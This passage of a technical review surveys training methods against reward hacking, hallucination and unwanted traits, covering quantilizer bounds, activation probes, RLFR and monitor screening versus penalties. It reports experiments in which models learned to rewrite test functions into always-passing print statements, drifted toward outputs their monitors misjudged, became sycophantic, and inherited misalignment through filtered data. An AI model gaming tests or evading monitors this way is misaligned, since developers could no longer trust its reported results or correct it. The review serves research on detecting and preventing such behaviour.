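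Best-of-N sampling and filtering for correctness also limit how much a response's probability can increase. Best-of-N multiplies it by at most N, so best-of-100 has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Keeping only correct attempts divides each one's probability by the success rate, which multiplies it by 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and by 67 for one it solves 1.5% of the time. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare successes on hard problems.

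The KL penalty limits overall drift but gives weak protection against rare harms, because KL divergence averages the changes in probability over all outcomes. Raising the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in ten, while keeping all other outcomes in proportion, adds only about 1.06 nats of divergence. The quantilizer in the example can move up to 4.6 nats from ordinary behaviour and still keep the chance of disaster to at most one in ten thousand, because it limits how much the probability of any single outcome can increase.

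*Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* is based on the related intuition that using a few particular words more often shouldn't make a text drastically better, so a large gain in reward from such a small change suggests an exploit. At each position, the method estimates the advantage of the model's most probable token. If that advantage is disproportionately high, the update makes the token less likely.

An experiment tested the idea on GPT2-small, an early and very small language model, training 50 models with the ordinary method and 50 with the new one. The reward was a sentiment score of up to about 0.5, but any text containing the word "Nietzsche" earned 1. After training, the word appeared in 85% of the ordinary models' texts and 26% of the new models' texts. Average sentiment without the bonus did not differ significantly between the two groups. The new models began to exploit the bonus near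 the end of training, so the method may only delay reward hacking. The experiment used a single prompt, and training took roughly 1.5 to 2.4 times as long with the new method.

This method and TailRL handle exceptional rewards in opposite ways. In the C++ experiment, exceptional rewards came from programs that really were faster, while in the GPT2 experiment they came from a planted flaw. Developers can't distinguish the two cases by the size of the reward, so they need other evidence about how an attempt earned its score.

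### Where the argument fails

The quantilizer's bound is useful only if ordinary behaviour is mostly safe. Suppose a coding model exploits its tests in 5% of attempts, and the exploits score highest. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would then choose an exploit every time, which the bound allows. The bound also applies to each choice separately. If a rule picks each step of a ten-step task from the better half of the options, the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

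Selection also compounds over rounds of training, because each round changes what counts as typical. With q = 0.01, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to one in ten thousand after one round and one in a hundred after two. After three rounds, the guarantee no longer limits the harm's probability. Keeping the better half each time has the same result after 20 rounds. A gradient step usually changes a model much less than a full round does, but long runs have thousands of steps. To keep the original bound, developers would have to limit every probability relative to the original model rather than its latest version.

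Selecting the most typical attempts also differs from quantilizing, which leaves the actions in its top fraction in their original proportions. Favouring the likeliest attempts makes rare behaviour rarer, which helps against rare harms, but it makes common faults more common. Suppose 60% of the attempts that pass a flawed test exploit it in the same way, and the other 40% share one honest solution. If selection squares these probabilities and rescales them, the exploit's share rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two.

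Repeated selection can also eliminate small groups from the data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated this with simple statistical distributions, selecting samples close to a reference in each generation. When each generation's data replaced the last, the smallest group disappeared completely with 100 or 300 samples and almost completely with 500. When old data stayed in the pool, the group shrank but survived. Mixing in original data gave similar protection in the proofs of Ferbach and colleagues.

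Some evidence suggests that likely attempts are better on average. In the experiments behind ExGRPO's low-entropy replay, sound reasoning had lower entropy than flawed reasoning. But this average is a poor guide to difficult problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the majority answer on such problems may reflect a systematic bias, and that a vote discards every other attempt regardless of its quality. Majority voting could also discourage honesty. If a task is impossible and seven of eight attempts invent the same plausible result, the vote rewards those seven and penalises the one that reports the failure. None of these experiments measured honesty, so this effect is an inference from the voting rule.

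## Selecting by scores read from a model's activations

Answer checks, length and agreement are all measured from an attempt's text. Some differences between attempts are hard to detect from text alone, such as whether a confident statement is true or whether a program passed its tests without cheating. A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, sometimes contain this information. GeoAlign compares activations only to find unusual attempts. Other methods use them to detect a particular concept, such as factual error, and select attempts by the result.

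### Turning a concept into a score

At each layer, Llama-3.1-8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers. To find a concept in these numbers, researchers record them for texts that show the concept and for texts that don't. The simplest score uses the difference between the two groups' averages, known as a *concept direction*:

d = mean(with the concept) − mean(without it)

The score of a new text is the dot product h · d, where h is the list of the model's activations on that text. Adding d to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, tends to make the model express the concept more strongly.

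A *linear probe* learns weights w and an offset b from labelled examples, and converts w · h + b into a probability. An *attention probe* also learns how much weight to give each token, which helps when only a few words of a long answer contain the evidence. Researchers often judge a probe by its AUC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

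A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. People or another model then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 features to compare GRPO attempts that earned high and low rewards. The high-reward attempts are also longer, so a feature that separates the two groups may reflect length instead of good reasoning.

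### Filtering, rewarding and picking the best

Scores can be used to filter training data. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes each training problem by the sparse-autoencoder features it would change in the model, then drops problems whose effects are too similar to those of problems already kept. This is meant to avoid redundancy, but a similar filter could remove examples that show an unwanted trait.

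A score can also change the reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, subtract it:

r′ = r − λs

Here s is the score and λ sets the strength. With a KL penalty of strength β, this multiplies a response's probability under the best policy by e^(−λs/β), before rescaling. Suppose s is the logarithm of the estimated chance that a response shows some trait, and that chance is 0.8 for one response and 0.2 for another. Setting λ to β divides the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 4, and setting it to 2β divides the ratio by 16. A filter can stop the data from teaching a trait, but a large enough λ can push the model in the opposite direction. *SteerRM* (2026) instead changes the reward by suppressing formatting-related features inside the reward model.

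The third use is best-of-N sampling, where the concept's score determines which response the user sees. This doesn't change the model's dispositions unless developers then train the model on the selected responses.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a probe as a reward for science answers that no program can check. Each question came with a list of criteria, and GPT-4o labelled which criteria each sample answer met. They trained a linear probe to predict those labels from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B. The probe's predictions agreed with the labels far better than the same model's written verdicts did, with an F1 score of 0.835 against 0.443.

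They then used the probe as the reward in GRPO. The trained model's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the reward came from an 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts. Computing rewards took 10.7 times as long with the larger judge as with the probe, but the whole run took only 1.26 times as long. GPT-4o supplied both the probe's labels and the final scores, so the probe-trained model may share its biases. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained model's answer to the untrained model's in 72 of 100 cases, but they did not compare the probe-trained model with the one trained on written verdicts.

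Probes on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models matched GPT-4o's labels more closely, but using them as rewards led to lower final scores of 0.588 and 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that these probes gave many attempts nearly the same extreme score, which left GRPO with less variation to learn from.

### Training a model to correct its false claims

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. They tested their method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), on Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google.

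To prepare the probes, the team had Gemma write four answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law and medicine. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about 65 checkable claims per answer, checked each one twice with a web search, and found 23% of the claims unsupported. Gemma then reviewed those claims and chose to maintain, retract or correct each one. Only 15% of its corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions withdrew the right claim. The team used these labels to train four probes, one each to find claims, estimate whether a claim is false, grade corrections and grade retractions.

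Each training step then works as follows:

1. The model in training answers a batch of questions.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the answers. Probes on the copy's activations locate the claims and flag those with at least a 70% estimated chance of being false.
3. The model in training writes 32 responses to each flagged claim, and each response maintains, retracts or corrects it.
4. The frozen copy reads these responses, and a probe estimates the chance that each correction or retraction succeeded. This estimate is the basis of the reward.
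5. The software compares the 32 rewards and updates the model.

The frozen copy also judges the responses in words. Unreadable responses receive a reward of −0.2, and vague ones receive zero. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the software reduces the reward for retractions by about a third. It also adjusts a further deduction to keep corrections and retractions near 60 to 40.

RLFR scores the response to each doubtful claim, which gives the model much more detailed feedback than the single score an ordinary reward model might give a whole answer. Computing the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search. However, preparing the probes had already required Gemini to check about five million claims.

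### Where the 58% reduction comes from

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on test questions. This figure describes the trained model together with the probes, which interrupt it as it writes. Their results give these averages per answer:

| Condition | False claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, without interruptions | 15.8 | 10 points |
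| Trained model, with its corrections and retractions inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims that these resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The first 10 points come from a change in the model's own disposition, because it makes fewer false claims even when nothing interrupts it. It makes almost as many claims per answer as it did before training (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the improvement does not come from saying less.

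The next 35 points come from the model making fewer false claims after a correction in the same answer. Much of this effect doesn't depend on the training, since the original model already had a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections. Training therefore accounts for less than half of the 58%. The 58% figure also uses best-of-32 sampling, which finds the most common action among 32 responses and then takes the highest-scoring response with that action. Without it, the reduction is about 57%.

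The last 13 points are the claims the model corrected or retracted, minus the true claims it wrongly changed. The probes mistakenly flag about one true claim per answer. The original model left between 29% and 44% of these flagged claims unchanged, depending on the run, but the trained model left almost none. This fits the reward rules, which specify no positive reward for maintaining a claim. The model has learned to change or withdraw a claim when challenged, whether or not the claim was true. Prasad and colleagues measured this only with their own fact-checking prompt, so we can only infer that the model would also give in more easily to a user who disputes a true statement.

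Inserted corrections also disrupted about 3% of answers. In an answer about the legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model first corrected a claim about a raid on a logging operation. It later said it did not know the case at all, then kept alternating between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for the two grading probes reduced false claims by 39% in total, but did not reduce them when the model answered without interruptions. This comparison used a single run, but it suggests that reinforcement learning contributed something that imitation did not. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so any systematic errors in its judgement would affect both.

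### Why the scorer is frozen

If the probes read the activations of the model in training, an update could raise the reward by improving the text or by changing the activations that accompany the same text. Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model prevents the latter, because the same text always gets the same score, but the model in training can still learn wording that the probes score too highly.

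After training, Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations. The share of detected errors that the model fixed was about 23% whether the probes used activations from the trained model or the frozen one, so training had not noticeably distorted the activations the probes rely on. But no run used the changing model as the scorer during training, so the experiment doesn't show that freezing the scorer was necessary.

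### Finding out what preference data teaches

Probes require developers to decide in advance which concept to look for. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), an early example of filtering training data by activation scores, found a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy, by comparing a model's activations when it showed the trait and when it did not. It then scored each training response by how much further its activations lay along that direction than those of the model's own response to the same prompt. Before fine-tuning, developers can use these scores to remove examples that are likely to strengthen the trait.

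*Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, looks for traits nobody has named in advance. The experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs come from Dolci, an open dataset, so the model does not learn from its own fresh attempts as it would in GRPO.

The method first groups sparse-autoencoder features that tend to occur together. For each pair of responses, it gives a feature +1 if it appears only in the preferred response, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. It then compares the feature's average score within one topic with its average elsewhere. For example, if flattery appears only in the preferred response in 30% of pairs about physics and only in the rejected one in 10%, its average for physics is +0.20. If its average elsewhere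 is +0.02, the difference is 0.18. The comparison matters because preferred responses are often longer, which makes many features more common in them regardless of topic. The software also splits the data in half and keeps only differences that have the same sign in both halves.

Bhalla and colleagues compared these predictions with how Llama-3.1-8B's responses changed after DPO. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between groups of features (R² = 0.9). A second version, which starts from types of prompt, explained 58%. They used prompts from Dolci itself and measured both the data and the responses with the same features. The comparison therefore shows that the model learned the patterns in its training data, but it doesn't show how far those patterns spread to other tasks.

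The tests also showed that some Dolci pairs favour compliance with unsafe requests, and others favour sycophantic answers to speculative questions about physics. The trained model did worse than before on standard tests of resistance to unsafe requests.

### Removing a concept from the learning signal

Once developers have found an unwanted concept, *Anatomy of Post-Training* offers four ways to stop the model from learning it. Data filtering removes the examples or tokens that show the concept. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward, as described above. Inoculation prompting instructs the model during training to show the concept, and omits the instruction afterwards. Activation steering adds the concept's direction to the model's activations during training.

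Inoculation and steering both make the concept likely before the update, which leaves less for training to change. The update pushes up the logit of a token in a preferred response in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. If an instruction to mention goblins raises the probability of the word "goblin" from 1% to 90%, that factor falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

To test the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B's training data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of bringing goblins into answers. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning. For another 5% of the DPO prompts, they created pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. This was enough to teach all five traits. Goblins, for example, came up in half of the answers on one set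 of test prompts.

All four methods reduced the planted traits, as judged by GPT-4.1, but token filtering was less reliable for the broad ones. Deleting a few words can remove most of what a model would learn about goblins from a text. Formality is spread across sentence structure and many small word choices, and few of those tokens look especially formal on their own, so a token filter leaves much of the trait in the text. The researchers did not test removing whole examples here, because they had planted the trait themselves and perfect removal would have restored ordinary training.

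Token filtering worked much better on formatting, where the trait is located in particular tokens. Training on Dolci makes models use more bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. Token filtering and reward shaping were the best at returning these to their earlier rates with little loss of accuracy. But targeting one of the five usually reduced the others too, because the scores often responded to formatted text in general. Scores based on sparse-autoencoder features were more specific but reduced the formatting less.

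Across four models of up to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Steering toward refusal on the preferred responses weakened the steering direction's effect on the trained model, which suggests training had counteracted that direction. Steering on the rejected responses worked better than steering on the preferred ones.

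The methods had less success with narrow habits. Four were tested, including sycophancy about physics and invented links to sensitive resources. The best intervention reduced each habit on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. General sycophancy hardly changed, even under strong reward shaping. It was already high before DPO, and Bhalla and colleagues found little in the DPO data that related to it.

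### A direction that tracks shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, applied a concept direction to reward hacking during GRPO. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their programs. An attempt earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

Hacking developed in three phases, a pattern that recurred in five runs of each model. In the first 10 steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts but still failed, because their own programs could not pass the checks in the new tests. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with simple print statements that always passed. This last phase started sooner when the number of correct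 solutions that could contribute to each update was limited, which agrees with earlier evidence that hacking spreads more easily when honest success is rare.

To find a direction for shortcuts, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. One pair concerned a workplace that rewards employees for closing support tickets. The speaker closes tickets without fixing anything in one sentence and fixes the problem in the other. They calculated the direction from 60 pairs, and it correctly ordered the sentences in each of the other 20.

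During training, the average shortcut score rose along with the rate of hacking. The score separated hacking attempts from the rest with an AUC of 0.97, while control directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely. The controls make it unlikely that the score reflects only general style, but it could still reflect a simpler cue, such as the rewritten test function that all the hacking attempts contained.

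Wu and Tang then used the score to change the reward. For each attempt they calculated z, the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeded the group's average. (The paper states that the score comes from the last token of the prompt. All attempts at a problem share that prompt, so such a score could not tell them apart, and the text is probably in error.) If z is positive, one version of the method subtracts αz from the reward and the other multiplies the reward by

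1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))

At the chosen strength of α = 2, this turns a positive reward negative, although the paper describes it as a discount. The next table shows what a successful hack earns at z = 1. For comparison, an honest attempt that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5.

| Method | Reward for the hack | Phi-4-mini's hacking rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.5 | 99.9% |
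| Multiplying, α = 1 | 0.94 | 84.0% |
| Subtracting, α = 2 | 1.5 | 64.8% |
| Multiplying, α = 2 | −1.62 | 24.9% |

With α = 1, multiplying always leaves a successful hack with a positive reward. With α = 2, subtracting pushes the reward below 0.5 only when z is above 1.5. Only multiplying with α = 2 gives every hack with an above-average score a lower reward than an honest failure, which probably explains the sharp fall in hacking. The formula can also penalize honest work, because a correct solution loses its whole reward if its shortcut score is even slightly above average. And if every attempt in a group is a hack, the hacks with below-average scores keep their full reward.

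The same method reduced Llama-3.2-3B's hacking rate from 78.9% to 15.1%. When attempts were penalised because another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, judged them to be hacks, the rates were 31.6% for Phi and 23.6% for Llama. Wu and Tang measured all these rates on test problems where the models could still rewrite the test function, so the rates reflect a real change in disposition. Phi's honest success rate recovered from 1.2% to 12.0%, still below the 15.2% it reached when trained without the opportunity to hack. Two larger Qwen models showed similar reductions in hacking, but the tables include no margins of error.

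### How far the scores can be trusted

A score can track a behaviour without measuring its cause. Wu and Tang also removed the shortcut direction from the activations while the model generated its training attempts, but Phi still ended up hacking 72.3% of the time. The experiment does not show whether the direction was not the main cause of hacking or the model learned to hack in a way that removing the direction did not prevent.

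Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined a related gap in two reward models. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, so one can calculate how much each component of the network contributes to it. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of swapping a component's activations between a preferred and a rejected response. The rank correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if they ranked the components in the same order, was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. One possible reason for the mismatch is that other components compensate when one changes.

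This gap can matter less for filtering than for rewards or steering, because the covariance identity shows that filtering requires only a correlation in the data. Rewards and steering change the model's text or activations over many steps, so they depend on the correlation still holding after those changes.

A probe may also detect something simpler than the property it was trained to detect, such as alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests and compared them with a classifier given only the words. On prompts written so that both harmful and harmless requests contained alarming words, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On a second set, the advantage was as small as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Filtering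 training data with such a probe would also remove harmless discussions of alarming subjects. The resulting model might then handle those subjects more cautiously, though this is an inference.

Training can also change the activations that a probe reads. Tsatsos applied probes from four models, unchanged, to further-trained versions of those models, which had been trained either on a stronger model's reasoning or to follow instructions. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC on the main test changed by no more than 0.03. After a 30° rotation, the new direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the old one, so a fixed probe can still capture most of the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

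A filter with a fixed threshold can change even when its AUC is stable, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank. If all the scores rise together, more examples pass the threshold. Tsatsos did not test reinforcement learning, because the available checkpoints had barely changed. Wu and Tang recalculated their directions after GRPO and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, but their runs lasted only 200 steps.

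Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can also learn substantially different features, according to work by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that the unstable features each carry little information and fall into groups that do recur across training runs. This favours scores based on groups of features, such as those in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, over scores based on a single feature.

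Few of these results have independent support. Goodfire produced both RLFR and *Anatomy of Post-Training*, and it tested RLFR on only one model and one task. Xie and colleagues, at New York University and Yale, provide separate evidence that a probe can serve as a reward, but they used it to reward meeting a list of criteria, not to reduce hallucinations. Wu and Tang, at Rutgers, studied only one kind of hack. A similar experiment by ariaw, Engels and Nanda (2025) also used a probe to detect hacking.

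## Removing attempts that misbehave

Developers can use a monitor to flag attempts that cheat. The monitor can be a program, a probe or another language model. *Screening* leaves flagged attempts out of training, so they have no effect on the update. The alternative is a *penalty*, which keeps them in the update with a lower reward, so that training makes them less likely. Experiments have found that a model can learn to cheat even when screening ensures that it never trains on cheating.

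### Screening and penalties with a perfect monitor

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model wrote solutions to medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and learned through GRPO. A correct solution earned 3 points and properly formatted code earned another 0.5. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name, but the prompt did not include this information.

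Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. Without intervention, the model began hacking within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After 200 steps, the models passed only their own version of the tests in 79% of responses to new problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. The new problems used other names for the test function, so the models had learned more than to replace a function with one particular name.

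Wong and colleagues then added a perfect monitor, which ran the real tests on every attempt. Their penalty was 3 points, so a hack earned the same 0.5 as an honest failure. Hacking stayed at about 0% with the penalty, but with screening it reached 0.9% and was slowly rising, even though no successful hack had entered an update.

The cause was the attempts that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. The monitor did not count these as hacks, so they stayed in training, and the habit of replacing the tests grew. A worked example shows why screening encourages this habit more than a penalty does. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts replace the tests, and a quarter of all attempts solve the problem whether or not they replace them:

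| Attempt | Number | Advantage with the penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the tests, solves the problem | 2 | +1.73 | +1.22 |
| Replaces the tests, fails the problem | 6 | −0.58 | removed |
| Leaves the tests alone, solves the problem | 2 | +1.73 | +1.22 |
| Leaves the tests alone, fails the problem | 6 | −0.58 | −0.82 |

With the penalty, attempts that replace the tests and attempts that leave them alone both have an average advantage of zero. Screening removes only the failed attempts that replace the tests, so the remaining attempts that replace them are all correct. Their average advantage is +1.22, while attempts that leave the tests alone average −0.31. Screening has created a correlation between replacing the tests and success, and the update reinforces it. (This assumes the software computes advantages after screening.) Removing every attempt that replaces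 the tests, whether or not it solves the problem, would avoid this particular failure.

Models trained with either method also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues did not expect this and suggest that hacking may be associated with poor reasoning in general.

### Monitors that make mistakes

The perfect monitor was possible only because the researchers had built the loophole themselves. To imitate weaker monitors, they flipped 10% or 30% of its verdicts at random. A penalty then misses some hacks and falls on some honest attempts. If the monitor is right with probability a and the model honestly solves a problem with probability p, the average rewards are

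hack: 3.5 − 3a  honest attempt: 3a − 2.5 + 3p

| Monitor accuracy | Hack | Honest attempt, solved 20% of the time | Honest attempt, solved 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Hacking gets more reward on average than an honest attempt when p, the model's chance of solving the problem honestly, is below 2(1 − a), or 20% for a monitor that is 90% accurate. The model initially solved about 20% of the training problems, so many of them were below that threshold. In one of the three runs with this monitor, hacks that escaped the penalty got more reward than the average attempt, and hacking took over. The three runs averaged 15% hacking. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 points would have cut the average reward for a hack to −0.1, below that of an honest failure, but it would also have increased the penalty for honest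 attempts that the monitor wrongly flagged.

This arithmetic can't explain all the results. It predicts much more hacking with the 70% monitor, but none of the penalty runs with that monitor ended above 20%. A hack has to occur and escape the monitor before training can reinforce it, and whether that happens in just three runs may depend on chance.

Two realistic monitors gave mixed results. The first, a linear probe on the model's activations, had an AUC of 0.99 on held-out examples. It was only 80% accurate during training with the penalty, yet none of those runs learned to hack, while one of the three screening runs did. The second, a judge based on Claude Haiku 4.5, was about 67% accurate before training and about 50% accurate during it. It caught 85% to 95% of the hacks but also flagged many honest attempts. Using it for the penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three runs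 that used it for screening learned to hack.

Across all five monitors, hacking ended above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. *Steering RL Training* warns that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion, and three runs per condition is still a small sample.

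The evidence on learning is somewhat stronger. Less accurate monitors led to models that solved fewer problems; the correlation between monitor accuracy and problems solved was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). GRPO applies a penalty to every token of an attempt, so a mistaken penalty discourages sound code, whereas mistaken screening only wastes the attempt. But when a monitor screened out more than half of a batch, the few hacks it missed had a large effect on the remaining attempts, and hacking could spread within a few steps.

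In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitors also lost about 16 points of accuracy between the first and last ten training steps, while their accuracy changed little in the other runs. The researchers saw signs that the models' responses had shifted toward forms the monitors misjudged, but they had too few runs to be sure.

### Ten runs instead of three

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper, added a medical chat task that partly rewards sycophancy. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the same researchers then repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per method and twice as many steps. This time, most runs with a penalty from an ordinary probe or judge ended in hacking.

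This probe failed where the earlier one had worked, and the main difference between them is probably their training data. The first was trained on hacks from the same coding task, while the new one was trained on other datasets, as a developer would have to do for a hack nobody had seen yet. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs and then repeated those runs with it, the model didn't learn to hack in any of them. That probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, although training shifted the activations it relied on.

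Simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Training can reinforce a real judge's errors because the judge makes the same mistake every time it sees the same feature, while random errors have no such pattern. In the first three runs with a judge based on Qwen3 235B, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses, so checking one judge with another would have revealed only part of the problem.

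Small penalties, or monitors that rarely fired, did not prevent hacking at all. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking but encouraged the model to lower the monitor's score in other ways. When the penalty was twice the reward for correctness and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Screening with a probe did not distort the activations, though some runs still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a judge, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

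### Honest solutions that teach hacking

Screening can also fail when the training data contain no cheating of any kind, as another 2025 experiment showed with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each programming problem came with a few test cases, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, because otherwise it would earn no reward. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.

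The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept honest ones. A language model checked the solutions, and the researchers then inspected them by hand and removed two or three hacks it had missed. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning and an honest program. After fine-tuning on these examples with the original system prompt, the model hacked less on new problems of the same kind, but after fine-tuning on them without the prompt, it hacked significantly more than before training.

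The reasoning in the examples may be the cause. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, said it intended to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that one test was wrong in 20%. In some, it considered a workaround before choosing the correct solution. The screening rule checked only the final program, so all of this reasoning remained.

The covariance identity from earlier needs a small change to cover this case, because the attempts no longer come from the distribution that training alters. For any attribute a, training pushes the model's average by

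E[a | prompt used for sampling, attempt kept] − E[a | prompt used for training]

For hacking, the first term is zero, so training directly pushes hacking down by the model's own hacking rate. For reasoning about tests, the first term is 50%. If the model would discuss tests in 10% of attempts without the prompt, training pushes that rate up by 40 points. A model that thinks more about passing tests may then hack more, even though every example it trained on ended in an honest solution.

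This also explains why training other OpenAI models on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. When a model hacks most of the time, training pushes it strongly toward honest programs, and the extra reasoning about tests adds little hacking. In every model, though, dropping the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

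### Rival explanations and missing tests

Labeling errors are unlikely to explain the effect, given the hand inspection. The effect also appeared in a second version of the experiment, in which the model chose between two ready-made programs, so nobody had to judge which one was a hack.

Another possibility is that screening changed the mix of problems. Problems where hacking is tempting would yield fewer honest solutions, leaving mainly problems where the model doesn't hack even if it talks about hacking. Sampling ten solutions per problem limits this effect. Even if the model hacked a problem 90% of the time, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts was honest. The problems where hacking is most tempting could still be under-represented.

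A broader explanation treats the result as ordinary *prompt distillation*, in which a model trains on text it wrote under a special prompt until it behaves the same way without the prompt. On this view, the instruction to pass the tests influenced every attempt, including the honest ones, and removing the worst outcomes left most of that influence in place. This agrees with the explanation from reasoning traces, but the influence could also be in the programs themselves.

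Alex Turner, who suggested that perfect labels might still lead to bad generalisation, thinks the result supports the view that training strengthens the reasons behind an action as well as the action. Critics replied that training on text about tests obviously makes such text more likely, which is a weaker claim than that training strengthens whatever computation originally produced the text. The experiment supports the weaker claim but can't settle the stronger one, which is part of a wider dispute over what reinforcement changes inside a model.

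Several experiments could separate these explanations. Training on the programs without the reasoning would show whether the programs contribute to the effect, and most of those who made a prediction expected the effect to largely disappear. Researchers could also rewrite the reasoning, exclude it from the loss, or keep only traces that don't mention tests. One of the experimenters guessed that halving the mentions of tests would cut the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. Longer training might reverse the effect, since it would keep pushing the model toward honest programs.

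The experiment fine-tuned a model on a small dataset with one type of task. The researchers think it almost certainly does not explain why current frontier models hack, since developers don't normally sample under a prompt that encourages hacking and then remove that prompt. The experiment does show that a screening rule can classify every outcome correctly and still fail to remove what leads to the unwanted behaviour from the data.

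### Traits that survive filtering

The guess of a smaller reduction for GPT-4o-mini reflects the possibility that a model can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a fuller account the following year. They prompted a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything other than numbers and punctuation, they fine-tuned a "student" on the sequences, starting from a copy of the same model without the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

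In the experiment closest to rejection sampling, from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the teacher was a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. It wrote step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. Students trained on the remaining solutions gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Some of these answers endorsed murder, although the training data contained nothing similar.

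The effect appeared almost only when the teacher and student had the same starting weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, but they reportedly share starting weights. Showing a model the same number sequences in its prompt, without training on them, did not pass on the trait. Cloud and colleagues therefore argue that the signal is specific to the network and has no meaning a reader could detect.

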